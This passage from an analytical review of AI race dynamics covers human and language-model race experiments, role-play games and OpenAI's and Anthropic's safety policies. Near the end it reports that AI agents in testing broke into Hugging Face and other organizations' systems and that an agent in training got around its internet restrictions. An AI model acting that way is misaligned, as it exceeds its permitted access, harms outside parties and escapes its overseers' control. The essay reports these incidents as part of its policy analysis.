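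Gan describes one arrangement in which the number of labs wouldn't matter. If every lab published all its capability research at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its own work added to the shared frontier. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without the threat of punishment. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and both practices give them a reason to race.

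## How people change course in experiments and role-play

The models so far assume how teams respond to each other, so they can't show whether real people would respond that way. Fernández Domingos and Han tested this with the volunteers' race, whose payoffs gave the first examples of a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each volunteer played a company competing with one other, and the prize of 100 points was worth £2.

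### Payoffs at three levels of risk

In each round, Unsafe earns a player 1.4 points more than Safe, whatever the rival does, so the only reason to choose Safe is the risk of a setback after winning or tying. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum risk of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different groups of volunteers. Over the expected nine rounds, a player that always makes the same choice can expect these payoffs:

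| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| **60%** | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| **90%** | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a 10 percent risk of disaster, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At the other two levels, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching its rival. At 90 percent, a player should choose Safe if it sees at least a 3 percent chance that its rival will too, compared with 68 percent at the middle level. People who reasoned this way would be far more careful at the highest risk.

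### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting any data, so that they couldn't change them to fit the results. They predicted that players would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that players' general attitudes to risk would be linked to how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

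From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk. At the higher level, where the maximum risk is 90 percent, the winner has about an even chance of losing everything if both players choose Unsafe that often. Each player can then expect roughly 35 points, compared with 59 if both always play Safe.

To measure attitudes to risk, Fernández Domingos and Han had each volunteer choose one of six gambles before the race. The safest paid 28 points for certain, and the riskiest paid either 2 or 70 points with equal probability. Players who chose riskier gambles were slightly less likely to play Unsafe, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

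After seeing the first results, Fernández Domingos and Han revised their model. The new version predicted a clearer difference at low risk, so they added the 10 percent group. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, more often than players at the two higher risk levels, although one figure caption in the paper has this reversed. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of players' averages.

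That comparison is weaker than it looks because it treats the two players in a pair as independent, although each could react to the other. The groups also took part at different times and had different backgrounds. South Africans made up 69 percent of the group facing a 10 percent risk and 23 percent of the group facing a 60 percent risk. In a regression that accounts for pairs and for players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk, the level of risk has no significant effect. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that the history of the race explains players' choices after the first round better than the level of risk does. But the effect of risk is not significant even in the version of their regression that leaves out the history.

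### Reacting to the rival's last move

The main findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. It estimates how the odds of playing Unsafe (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) vary with what happened earlier in the race.

A player's choice is most strongly linked to the rival's last move. In one version of the regression, the odds of playing Unsafe are 2.3 times as high after the rival played Unsafe as after it played Safe. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after the rival played Safe would choose it 70 percent of the time after the rival played Unsafe. The player's own last move makes no clear difference. Players who started with Unsafe had about a quarter higher odds of playing it in later rounds, although this result is only borderline significant once the regression includes the previous round.

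Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis, which allows each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play, gives different results. After a round in which a player chose Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raises the odds that the player will choose Unsafe next by a third, which just misses statistical significance. The increase is 83 percent in the equivalent version of the main regression. If the rival played Safe, a player's own Unsafe move nearly halves the odds that the player will choose Unsafe again. The two analyses disagree about the effect of the player's own last move, although Fernández Domingos and Han describe them as agreeing.

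The comparison suggests that players' choices were linked to their rival's last move partly because some pairs played Unsafe more than others throughout the race. Since the players were strangers paired at random, these differences may have developed from how the two treated each other early on. The evidence that players influenced each other is therefore stronger than the evidence that they copied each other from one round to the next, as players with conditional strategies do in the evolutionary models.

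### Ahead or behind

The title of the paper says that falling behind drives unsafe development. The regressions support this only in some situations. They include interaction terms, which let the effect of a player's position depend on what both players did in the previous round. Adding the relevant terms together gives the change in the odds of playing Unsafe for each step by which a player is further ahead:

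| Previous round | Main regression | Preregistered analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Both played Safe** | −26% | −25% |
| **Player Safe, rival Unsafe** | −8% | +11% |
| **Player Unsafe, rival Safe** | +19% | +7% |
| **Both played Unsafe** | +23% | +35% |

After both players have chosen Safe, the one behind is more likely than the one ahead to choose Unsafe next. After both have chosen Unsafe, the one ahead is more likely to choose it again.

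Even the effect in the first row is fragile. It is barely significant in the main regression (*p* = 0.048), and it isn't significant if the regression leaves out players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.11) or in the preregistered analysis (*p* = 0.06). In a simpler version without interaction terms or first-round choices, being a step ahead is associated with about 11 percent higher odds of playing Unsafe, but this isn't significant either.

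The results are mixed partly because a player's position depends on their past choices. A player leads by half a step for each extra time they have played Unsafe compared with their rival. People who like to play Unsafe therefore tend to be ahead and to keep playing Unsafe, which can hide any tendency for a given person to take more risks when behind. Including first-round choices in the regression removes some of this effect, which may be why the result then becomes clearer.

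Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the laggards' behavior to a fear of falling behind, but players trying to maximize their expected points could behave the same way. A player certain to lose can't suffer a setback, so playing Unsafe earns it an extra 1.4 points per round at no risk. For a player certain to win, one more Unsafe round in a nine-round race adds 6.7 percentage points to the risk of a setback if the maximum risk is 60 percent. The expected loss is about 7.5 points, more than the 1.4 it gains. If the maximum risk is 10 percent, the expected loss is only about 1.2 points, so even a player certain to win should play Unsafe.

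If players act on calculation rather than fear, their position should matter less when the maximum risk is 10 percent. The published regressions combine all three levels of risk and don't test this. The volunteers also explained their choices in a survey after the race, but the paper doesn't analyze their answers.

Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people also tended to take more risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took more of the prize. But in their own race experiment, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. If it hurt both players, a laggard would have something to lose from its own gamble, so the experiment is weak evidence of how laggards would behave when a disaster would hurt everyone.

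### A model of the volunteers' choices

Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model to interpret these results. It includes Han and colleagues' three strategies and a fourth, Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies its rival's last move. They added this fourth strategy because many volunteers chose Unsafe in the first round and then seemed to respond to their rivals.

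When imitation in the model strongly favors higher earners, the most common strategy depends on the maximum risk. Always Unsafe is most common below about 20 percent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe between 20 and 60 percent, and Conditionally Safe above 60 percent.

This follows from the payoffs against a Conditionally Safe rival. If a player starts with Safe and then copies the rival, both play Safe throughout and expect 59 points. If the player starts with Unsafe and then copies, the two take turns playing Unsafe, and the one that started with Unsafe finishes half a step ahead if the number of rounds is odd and level if it is even. That player expects about 62 points when the maximum risk is 60 percent, but only about 47 when it is 90 percent.

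When the risk of a setback is very high, a player can do better by losing the race. A Conditionally Safe player that loses to an Always Unsafe one has no risk of a setback and keeps, on average, 16.6 points from the individual rounds. An Always Unsafe player that ties with another one averages only 6.8 points when the maximum risk is 90 percent.

In this version of the model, nearly everyone plays Unsafe when the maximum risk is just below 60 percent, and almost nobody does when it is 90 percent. But the volunteers chose Unsafe equally often at 60 and 90 percent. To match their behavior, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation depend much less on earnings. In the version that fits best, a player has a 52 percent chance of copying someone who earned 10 points more, barely higher than if earnings made no difference. Players also pick a strategy at random 5 percent of the time.

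This fit is weak evidence that the volunteers followed these four strategies. A population that chose among them at random would play Unsafe half the time, which is already close to the volunteers' 56 to 64 percent. The model also has only three averages to match, one for each level of risk. The strongest evidence for the model is that its revised version correctly predicted more Unsafe play at 10 percent risk before anyone had collected the data, though that difference disappears in the regression that controls for players' backgrounds.

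### When speed costs money

Earlier experiments on patent races differ in that players must spend money to go faster. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a 1987 model by Harris and Vickers in which progress depends partly on luck and competitors can change their investment during the race.

The results gave the model only limited support. Tied players invested more as they approached the end, as the model predicts, but this may have been part of a wider tendency to invest more as the race progressed. The size of the gap between players mostly didn't affect investment in the way the model predicts. Leaders invested no more than followers, unless the followers were far behind, and a wider gap didn't turn the race into a near-monopoly for the leader.

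Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found behavior closer to theory in a race without luck. Players could stay put or advance one or two steps, as in the earlier patent race, but if both invested, each also gained an extra step from the other's research. Theory makes a similar prediction for this race, that level players should race hard and a player at least two steps behind should give up.

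On average, players did make the most effort when they were level and the least when they were behind. They also moved closer to the theoretical prediction with practice over the ten races each played. But players wasted some effort even when one of them started ahead, although in theory the other should have given up before wasting any.

So laggards in this experiment tended to slow down, while those in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were more likely to speed up in some situations. The costs explain much of the difference. A laggard in a patent race pays for its effort and gets nothing back if it loses. In the AI race, playing Unsafe costs less than playing Safe, and the setback affects only players that win or tie. In real AI development, a company can go faster by spending more on computing power or by cutting corners on safety. A laggard short of money might spend less on computing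 power and cut more corners on safety, but neither experiment let players do both.

Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could cooperate on research or work separately. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started at different points, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. This fits the earlier concern that pacing would be harder to sustain near a finish line.

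People may also respond more gradually than the models predict. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races for a series of prizes. In theory, small changes in the rules determine whether competition lasts or one side takes a permanent lead. The players' strategies changed much less than the theory predicts, and in most versions of the race one side ended up with a lasting lead. A model in which people make mistakes, but larger ones less often, described their behavior better. Real developers are therefore unlikely to switch from racing to pacing at exactly the levels of risk that the models calculate.

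### Role-playing the race

Players in these experiments could choose only how fast to go or how much to invest. Players in a role-playing game can also negotiate, spy, make treaties and go to war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

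Two of the game's four teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet or Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects. It can keep either decision secret. All the teams decide before learning what the others have done, and a facilitator then works out the results.

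The teams are racing towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. At the end, a dice roll typically determines whether a team's AI is safe. If several teams deploy AI systems, each team rolls separately, and the game ends badly if any system is unsafe. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would be 80 percent with one system, 64 percent with two and 51 percent with three.

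In the role-play games, companies almost always raced when research was public. They spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, but those aiming for transformative AI either left safety work until the end or tried to get others to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered teams the option to delay deployment because of immediate safety concerns, but no team took it.

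Teams sometimes paused earlier, before anyone had reached the most advanced AI, and this often prevented a catastrophe. Holding back therefore seems to have been easier when no team had a finished system. By the last turn, several teams often had one. A team that held back then would have lost its last chance to deploy, and a rival's AI could still have caused the disaster.

Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. In these games, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one chose to cheat. Some teams signed a treaty and continued the banned research in secret. Agreements were also fragile because a newly elected American president might abandon the previous one's commitments. None of the race models allows for a change of government partway through.

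Laggards in the games also did things that the models leave out. In quite a few games, the second-place side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and it could quickly erase a lead. If a rival can steal the technology or attack, even a leader with a large lead may have reason to hurry, unlike in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see agreements that guarantee each state's independence as essential, because without them the losing side may consider a rival's victory a threat to its existence.

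These observations come from the memories of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They filled in standard reports for only 17 of the 43 games, and they shared lessons with one another throughout, so their impressions are not independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

Some of the results also follow from the game's rules. Its designers set it up so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so it isn't surprising that governments often struggled to keep up. Asking teams in secret whether they will comply with a treaty may also give them the idea of cheating.

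The choice of players could have biased the results in either direction. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Even these players never delayed deployment. But they were playing roles with nothing real to lose, and may have behaved as they expected ruthless companies to behave.

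Role-play is most useful for finding moves that a model should include, such as theft, sabotage and broken treaties. It can't show how often real teams would make these moves, or what causes them, because nobody varied one condition while keeping the others fixed. Fernández Domingos and Han varied one condition, the maximum risk, but only in races between two people. An experiment could test what the models predict about the number of teams and shared disasters by comparing races of two, three and five players. A setback would hurt all the players in some races and only the reckless player in others.

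## How language models play races of two to five companies

Experiments with three or five people per race need many volunteers, but researchers can run many races between language models cheaply. *Humans Are More Diverse*, a study by Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, has language models play the same race as the volunteers and a version for three to five companies. Fernández Domingos and Han, who ran the experiment with people, also worked on this study.

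Each model plays the head of a company. Before each round, a program sends every model a prompt with the round number, the maximum risk of a setback, the state of the race and the previous round's moves. The models answer without seeing each other's answers. Ordinary software then works out everyone's progress and payoffs and whether the race ends, so a model's poor arithmetic can affect its choices but not the calculation of results. In each race described here, copies of the same model play all the companies.

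Some prompts add a persona. One set of personas has six levels of willingness to take risks, based on the kind of gambles the volunteers chose between. In another set, the executive believes either that rival firms do better if they all show restraint or that each can gain only at the others' expense.

### Knowing the rules without following the race

A model can give a valid answer in every round without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues therefore tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 41 questions about the race and collected 685 answers:

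| What the questions tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| **Payoffs in a single round** | 100% |
| **Recall of the rules** | 97.4% |
| **Scores at the end of a race** | 53.3% |
| **Working out the current state** | 37.0% |
| **Working out the state after a move** | 22.2% |
| **Expected payoffs** | 16.7% |

The last two rows matter most for strategy. To weigh the risk of a setback against the extra income, a model must be able to work out how one more Unsafe round changes its position and expected payoff. If a model that can't do this plays Safe, it may be reacting to the word "safe" in the prompt rather than to the risk.

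Two further tests support this doubt. In one, the prompt included a card with the correct payoffs, progress and risk for every combination of moves in the round. Unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, and the model earned no more than before. In the other, Pham and colleagues presented the race as several stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. The model played the same way in every story when Q meant Safe, but its play depended on the story when P meant Safe, although the rules and payoffs were identical.

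The letter test is weak evidence about strategy, because the design didn't fully separate the choice of letters from other differences between runs. The model also failed the accompanying comprehension test, answering only 12.5 percent of the questions about changes in the state correctly. Still, a player that cared only about its payoffs would ignore which letter stood for Safe.

Qwen2.5-7B is a small model and is not one of the seven that Pham and colleagues compare with people. Those seven may understand the race much better, but the study shows only which moves they made and doesn't test whether they understood the consequences.

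### Two copies of the same model

In the first five rounds of a two-player race, people played Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 played Unsafe 22 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent.

These averages hide differences in how the models responded to risk. For five of them, Pham and colleagues give the rate of Unsafe play over whole races at each level of maximum risk:

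| Model | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| **Gemini-3-Flash** | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| **Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite** | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, but still too often to score well at the highest risk level. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, two players who each choose Unsafe 70 percent of the time can expect roughly 25 points each, compared with 59 if both always play Safe. The two GPT models barely changed their choices as the risk rose.

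Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the level of risk. It played Unsafe in nearly every round at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent, and its overall average implies that it almost never did so at 60 percent either. When two players make the same choice, Unsafe gives them a slightly higher payoff at 10 percent and Safe gives them a far higher one at 60 and 90 percent, so the model usually made the better of the two choices at each level.

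It is unclear whether Claude Opus 5 would play this well against a different rival. Its opponent was a copy of itself with the same information, so the two nearly always made the same move. They would both play Safe throughout the race whether their strategy was to always play Safe, to copy the rival, or to decide based only on the risk. Pham and colleagues find that the rival's last move strongly predicts Claude Opus 5's next move, but they point out that this is because both copies respond to the same level of risk.

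The study's title refers to the variety in how people played. A program sorted the first five rounds of 760 players (340 people and 60 runs of each model) into eleven common patterns, leaving about an eighth of the players unsorted. People followed all eleven patterns, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's runs fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

Each model's choices varied less than people's partly because the comparison set hundreds of different people against repeated runs of one model with nearly the same prompt, which is more like asking one person to play 60 times. The models also differed greatly from each other, so a mixed group would have looked more varied. The narrow range within each model would matter if several competing companies relied on the same model for advice, because they might all make the same mistake at once.

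### Adding a third, fourth and fifth company

Races with three to five companies use the multi-team payoffs of Han and colleagues, with the same prize and setback rule as before. With these payoffs, if each company must choose one action for the whole race, everyone playing Safe is an equilibrium only when the maximum risk is above 52 percent for two companies, 69 percent for three, 78 percent for four and 83 percent for five.

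At a maximum risk of 60 percent, adding a third company turns the game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, and it is still a prisoner's dilemma with five. At 10 and 90 percent, the type of game is the same with any number of companies from two to five.

Pham and colleagues ran these races with two models, using ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of companies. The rates of Unsafe play, averaged over the three levels of risk, show no steady trend:

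| Model | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |

This is consistent with the theory, which predicts little change between three and five companies at these levels of risk. A better test would compare two companies with three at 60 percent risk, but the study has no matched two-company races.

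The separate two-player races allow only a rough comparison. At 60 percent risk, where an increase was predicted, GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe 50 percent of the time with one rival and 84 percent with two. Its rate also rose by about 26 points at the other two risk levels, where the type of game doesn't change, so most of the increase at 60 percent must have another cause, such as the different round payoffs or the longer prompt.

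Neither model adjusted much to the danger in these larger races. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe at least 80 percent of the time even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, where a winner that plays this way usually loses everything. GPT-5-nano played mostly Safe even at 10 percent, where companies earn more if they all play Unsafe.

### Position and persona

In the larger races, Pham and colleagues call a company a leader if it is ahead or tied for first, a trailer if it is alone in last place, and otherwise a middle company. GPT-5-nano's rate of Unsafe play depended on its position, but the direction changed with the persona in the prompt:

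| Persona | Leader | Middle | Trailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| **Cautious** | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| **Moderate** | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| **Risk-seeking** | 63% | 54% | 50% |

Companies that were behind took more risks when the models had no persona, but companies that were ahead took more risks when the models had a moderate or risk-seeking persona. Fernández Domingos and Han's title suggests that people, like the models without a persona, take more risks when they are behind. Pham and colleagues doubt that being ahead caused the leaders to take more risks, because players that often choose Unsafe tend to end up ahead, as they also did in the experiment with people.

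The pattern in the first two rows may also be misleading. As long as every company plays Safe, all are tied for first and count as leaders, so middle companies and trailers exist only in races where somebody has already played Unsafe. If some races are more reckless than others from the start, companies that are behind will seem to take more risks even if their position doesn't affect their choices. An experiment could test whether position matters by assigning companies random starting positions.

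GPT-5.4-nano's choices depended far more on its persona than on its position in the race. Whether it was ahead or behind, it played Unsafe less than 4 percent of the time with a cautious persona and more than 88 percent of the time with a moderate or risk-seeking one.

In a separate comparison of seven models, changing the assigned persona from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, whereas the volunteers' attitudes to risk were hardly related to their play. Assigned personas don't always have such an effect. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compared people with earlier language models in a wargame, found no significant difference even between simulated players described as pacifists and those described as aggressive sociopaths.

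A simulation of AI companies needs some description of each company, and in these races a single sentence of that description could affect the language models' choices more than the payoffs did. If a researcher describes one company as bold and another as careful, the result may largely reflect what the researcher already believed about them.

### Careful in one game, reckless in another

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models in a game where a disaster hits all the players, instead of a setback hitting only one. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have kept. Split equally, the target requires 20 units from each player, half of what they started with, so reaching it benefits the group only if the chance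 of catastrophe is above 50 percent.

Four of the five models contributed close to an equal share at every risk level above zero. Four of the models also contributed when there was no risk, though this only cost them money. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half their games at 90 percent risk and in none at 10 percent.

Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite contributed exactly an equal share in almost every game, yet it played Unsafe most of the time in the race, so a model's caution in one game poorly predicts its behavior in another. This contrast doesn't show that a common disaster makes models careful, because the two games differ in many ways, including the wording of the prompt and the prize for being first.

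Huynh and colleagues also asked the models whether a player would earn more by contributing an equal share and reaching the target or by contributing nothing and missing it. Three models mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount. Passing a comprehension test like the one Qwen2.5-7B failed would therefore not prove that a model's play will match its answers.

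Mixing models in one group revealed problems that did not appear in groups of identical copies. Six copies of Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite always reached the target, but replacing one with Qwen3-235B, which usually contributes nothing in the last round, reduced that to 11 of 30 games. Cooperation among many players failed because one player stopped cooperating, just as one team's departure ends safe play among several Conditionally Safe teams.

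Population size also affected which model would spread by imitation. In a population of six, imitation favored the model that contributed least, because it always earned more than the others in its game. In a population of 30, imitation favored Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. Similarly, in Han and colleagues' race model, safe strategies need a higher risk to spread when the population is small.

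Models differ just as much when they make a one-time choice. *GT-HarmBench* put 15 models in prisoner's dilemmas based on AI risks, such as whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their deployment. Grok 4.1 Fast cooperated 2 percent of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98 percent. Cooperation should be easier in a stag hunt, and Gemini 3 Flash did cooperate more, in 85 percent of stag hunts compared with 18 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. But Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated less, in 70 percent of stag hunts.

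Some researchers see a consistent style in each developer's models. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, describes an earlier prisoner's dilemma tournament in which Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt them. The study finds similar differences in its own simulations. The race results only partly fit this pattern. All three Gemini models often played Unsafe, but OpenAI's two nano models were at opposite extremes in the larger races.

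### What simulated companies can be used for

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a richer simulation, in which language models run six AI companies for 40 months. Each company divides its budget between research, safety and product development, while simulated customers, investors and a regulator respond. In one run, the companies spent between about 10 and 44 percent of their budgets on safety, and the highest spender changed repeatedly. A critical incident reduced the leading company's market share by 36 percentage points in one month.

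These numbers depend on rules that Dave and colleagues chose, such as how many customers leave after an incident. The researchers use the simulation to generate hypotheses, mainly about the design of AI benchmarks, rather than to predict the future. They also run a version in which simple fixed rules replace the language models. If both versions give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on quirks of the language models. In one small comparison, the two versions gave opposite results for market concentration.

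Simulations with language models can include behavior that is hard to put into equations, such as reading news of an accident, negotiating or reacting to a regulator. The models may also find strategies that a theorist left out. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), for instance, models play developers, regulators and users. Developers and regulators tended to behave worse when users trusted them only conditionally than when users trusted them fully. A theorist could then examine this result in a formal model.

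Language models' play in these races doesn't yet predict what companies will do. A real developer has investors, staff, legal duties and years of experience with its rivals, and it loses money if it misjudges them, whereas a model has only a short prompt and loses nothing. Matching the human average doesn't solve this problem, because GPT-5.4-nano came within two points of the volunteers' average but played differently from them.

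This evidence is more direct if companies let language models make some of these decisions. The relevant test would then run the model a company uses, with that company's instructions, against different rivals rather than copies of itself.

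## How real developers respond to their rivals

Two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have written rules that make some of their precautions depend on what other developers do. In 2026, both also paused some training and promised to admit outside evaluators. Most dynamic models assume that a team's caution depends on how its rivals behave, and these rules and actions allow a rough check on that assumption.

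### OpenAI's rule for lowering safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the dangerous abilities that the company tests its models for and the precautions each one requires. The tests cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to speed up AI research. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, such as the death of thousands of people, and Critical capability if it creates a new kind of danger.

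One clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in an area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it.

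The Conditionally Safe teams in the evolutionary models automatically copy a rival's unsafe move. OpenAI's clause only permits the company to loosen its safeguards in response, and they must remain stricter than the rival's. If two companies had this clause and obeyed it, they couldn't keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. But a third company with no such rule could lead both to loosen their safeguards until they were only slightly stricter than its own.

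The number of companies therefore matters, because the weakest safeguards in a larger group are likely to be weaker. If rivals' safeguards fell at random on a scale from 0 to 1, the weakest of two would average 0.33 and the weakest of five 0.17.

How far OpenAI could lower its safeguards to match a careless rival also depends on the kind of disaster. A terrorist who can already get help from a rival's unprotected model gains little from a second one, so weaker safeguards at OpenAI might add little risk. But if the danger is that a powerful model escapes human control, a second poorly guarded model could also escape, and OpenAI would struggle to meet its condition about overall risk.

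Rivals can also influence an ordinary release. When OpenAI's safety advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework doesn't apply the clause's conditions to that judgment.

### Anthropic's rules for waiting

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but added that this had not happened yet. Anthropic was therefore responding to what it expected rivals to do, like a team in a stag hunt that doubts whether the other will play Safe.

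The new policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as models that could double the pace of AI progress. The table compares them with OpenAI's clause:

| Rule | What it depends on | What the company does | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: careless rival** | A rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | Keeps its safeguards |
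| **Anthropic: clear lead** | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delays until it can strongly argue that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | Need not delay |
| **Anthropic: careful rivals** | All competitors with such models can make that argument | Matches or exceeds their precautions, and delays if necessary | Need not delay |
| **Anthropic: better precaution** | A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it | Need not act |

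Anthropic's commitments don't require it to delay when a careless rival is close behind. Its rule about a clear lead fits Armstrong and colleagues' static model but is nearly the opposite of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy at moderate risk, in which the leader waits only when its lead is small.

The commitment about careful rivals applies only if every rival qualifies, so it is less likely to apply when there are more rivals. If each rival independently had an 80 percent chance of qualifying, the commitment would apply 80 percent of the time with one rival and 41 percent of the time with four.

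The two companies also differ in the proof they need, as the last column of the table shows. OpenAI needs proof that a rival is careless before it may reduce its safeguards. Anthropic must wait only if it has proof that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful, and it acknowledges that it will often lack this information. Secrecy between companies therefore weakens Anthropic's commitments but leaves OpenAI's safeguards in place.

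These commitments set only a minimum. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still has an appendix on competitors.

There were also other reasons for the change besides rivalry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, explains that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger expensive precautions or a pause. A company that wanted fewer limits might also blame its rivals, so the policy is weaker evidence of why Anthropic changed its promises, although it is good evidence of what they are.

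### Pauses after accidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. Its next major model, Astra, was approaching the Critical level for cyberattacks. New safety monitoring increased the computing power OpenAI needed by about 20 percent.

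Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. In November, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was pausing training and holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires stronger evidence of good behavior at each stage.

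These pauses look like responses to OpenAI's own accidents, although publicity may have added pressure. OpenAI calls its approach "pacing" and argues that safety work must stay ahead of capability, which resembles the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But it ties each pause to its own standards rather than to a rival's speed, so its behavior is closer to the models in which teams learn about a technology than to those in which they copy one another.

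Several models could explain OpenAI's pauses, and it's impossible to tell from the pauses alone which reason mattered. OpenAI may have slowed to avoid private setbacks, such as lost customers or lawsuits, without considering the rest of the industry. It may have decided that the danger was high enough to justify slowing alone, as a firm does above the upper cutoff in the pacing model. Or it may have expected its rivals to slow down too.

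Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and stopped outside cyber evaluations, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Its pause, too, therefore looks more like a response to its own accidents than to OpenAI.

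Two companies that slow down at about the same time can seem to be cooperating even if neither is responding to the other, as the two copies of Claude Opus 5 did in the simulated races. In the companies' case, similar models caused similar accidents at both within a few months.

A better test would be to see what a company does when an accident slows only its rival. Even then, news of the accident might worry every company. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a rival has slowed its training, because the models it releases depend on decisions it made months before.

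A few cases can show that developers sometimes respond in a certain way, but not how often they do or whether a rival's conduct caused the response. Without a comparison, the cases also can't confirm a model. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done after the same accident if it had had no rivals, or if a competitor had been further ahead.

### A promise to admit outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but did not commit Anthropic to slow down alone. He did commit the company to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, without waiting for its rivals, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei called this the key step in verifying any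 commitment on the pace of development.

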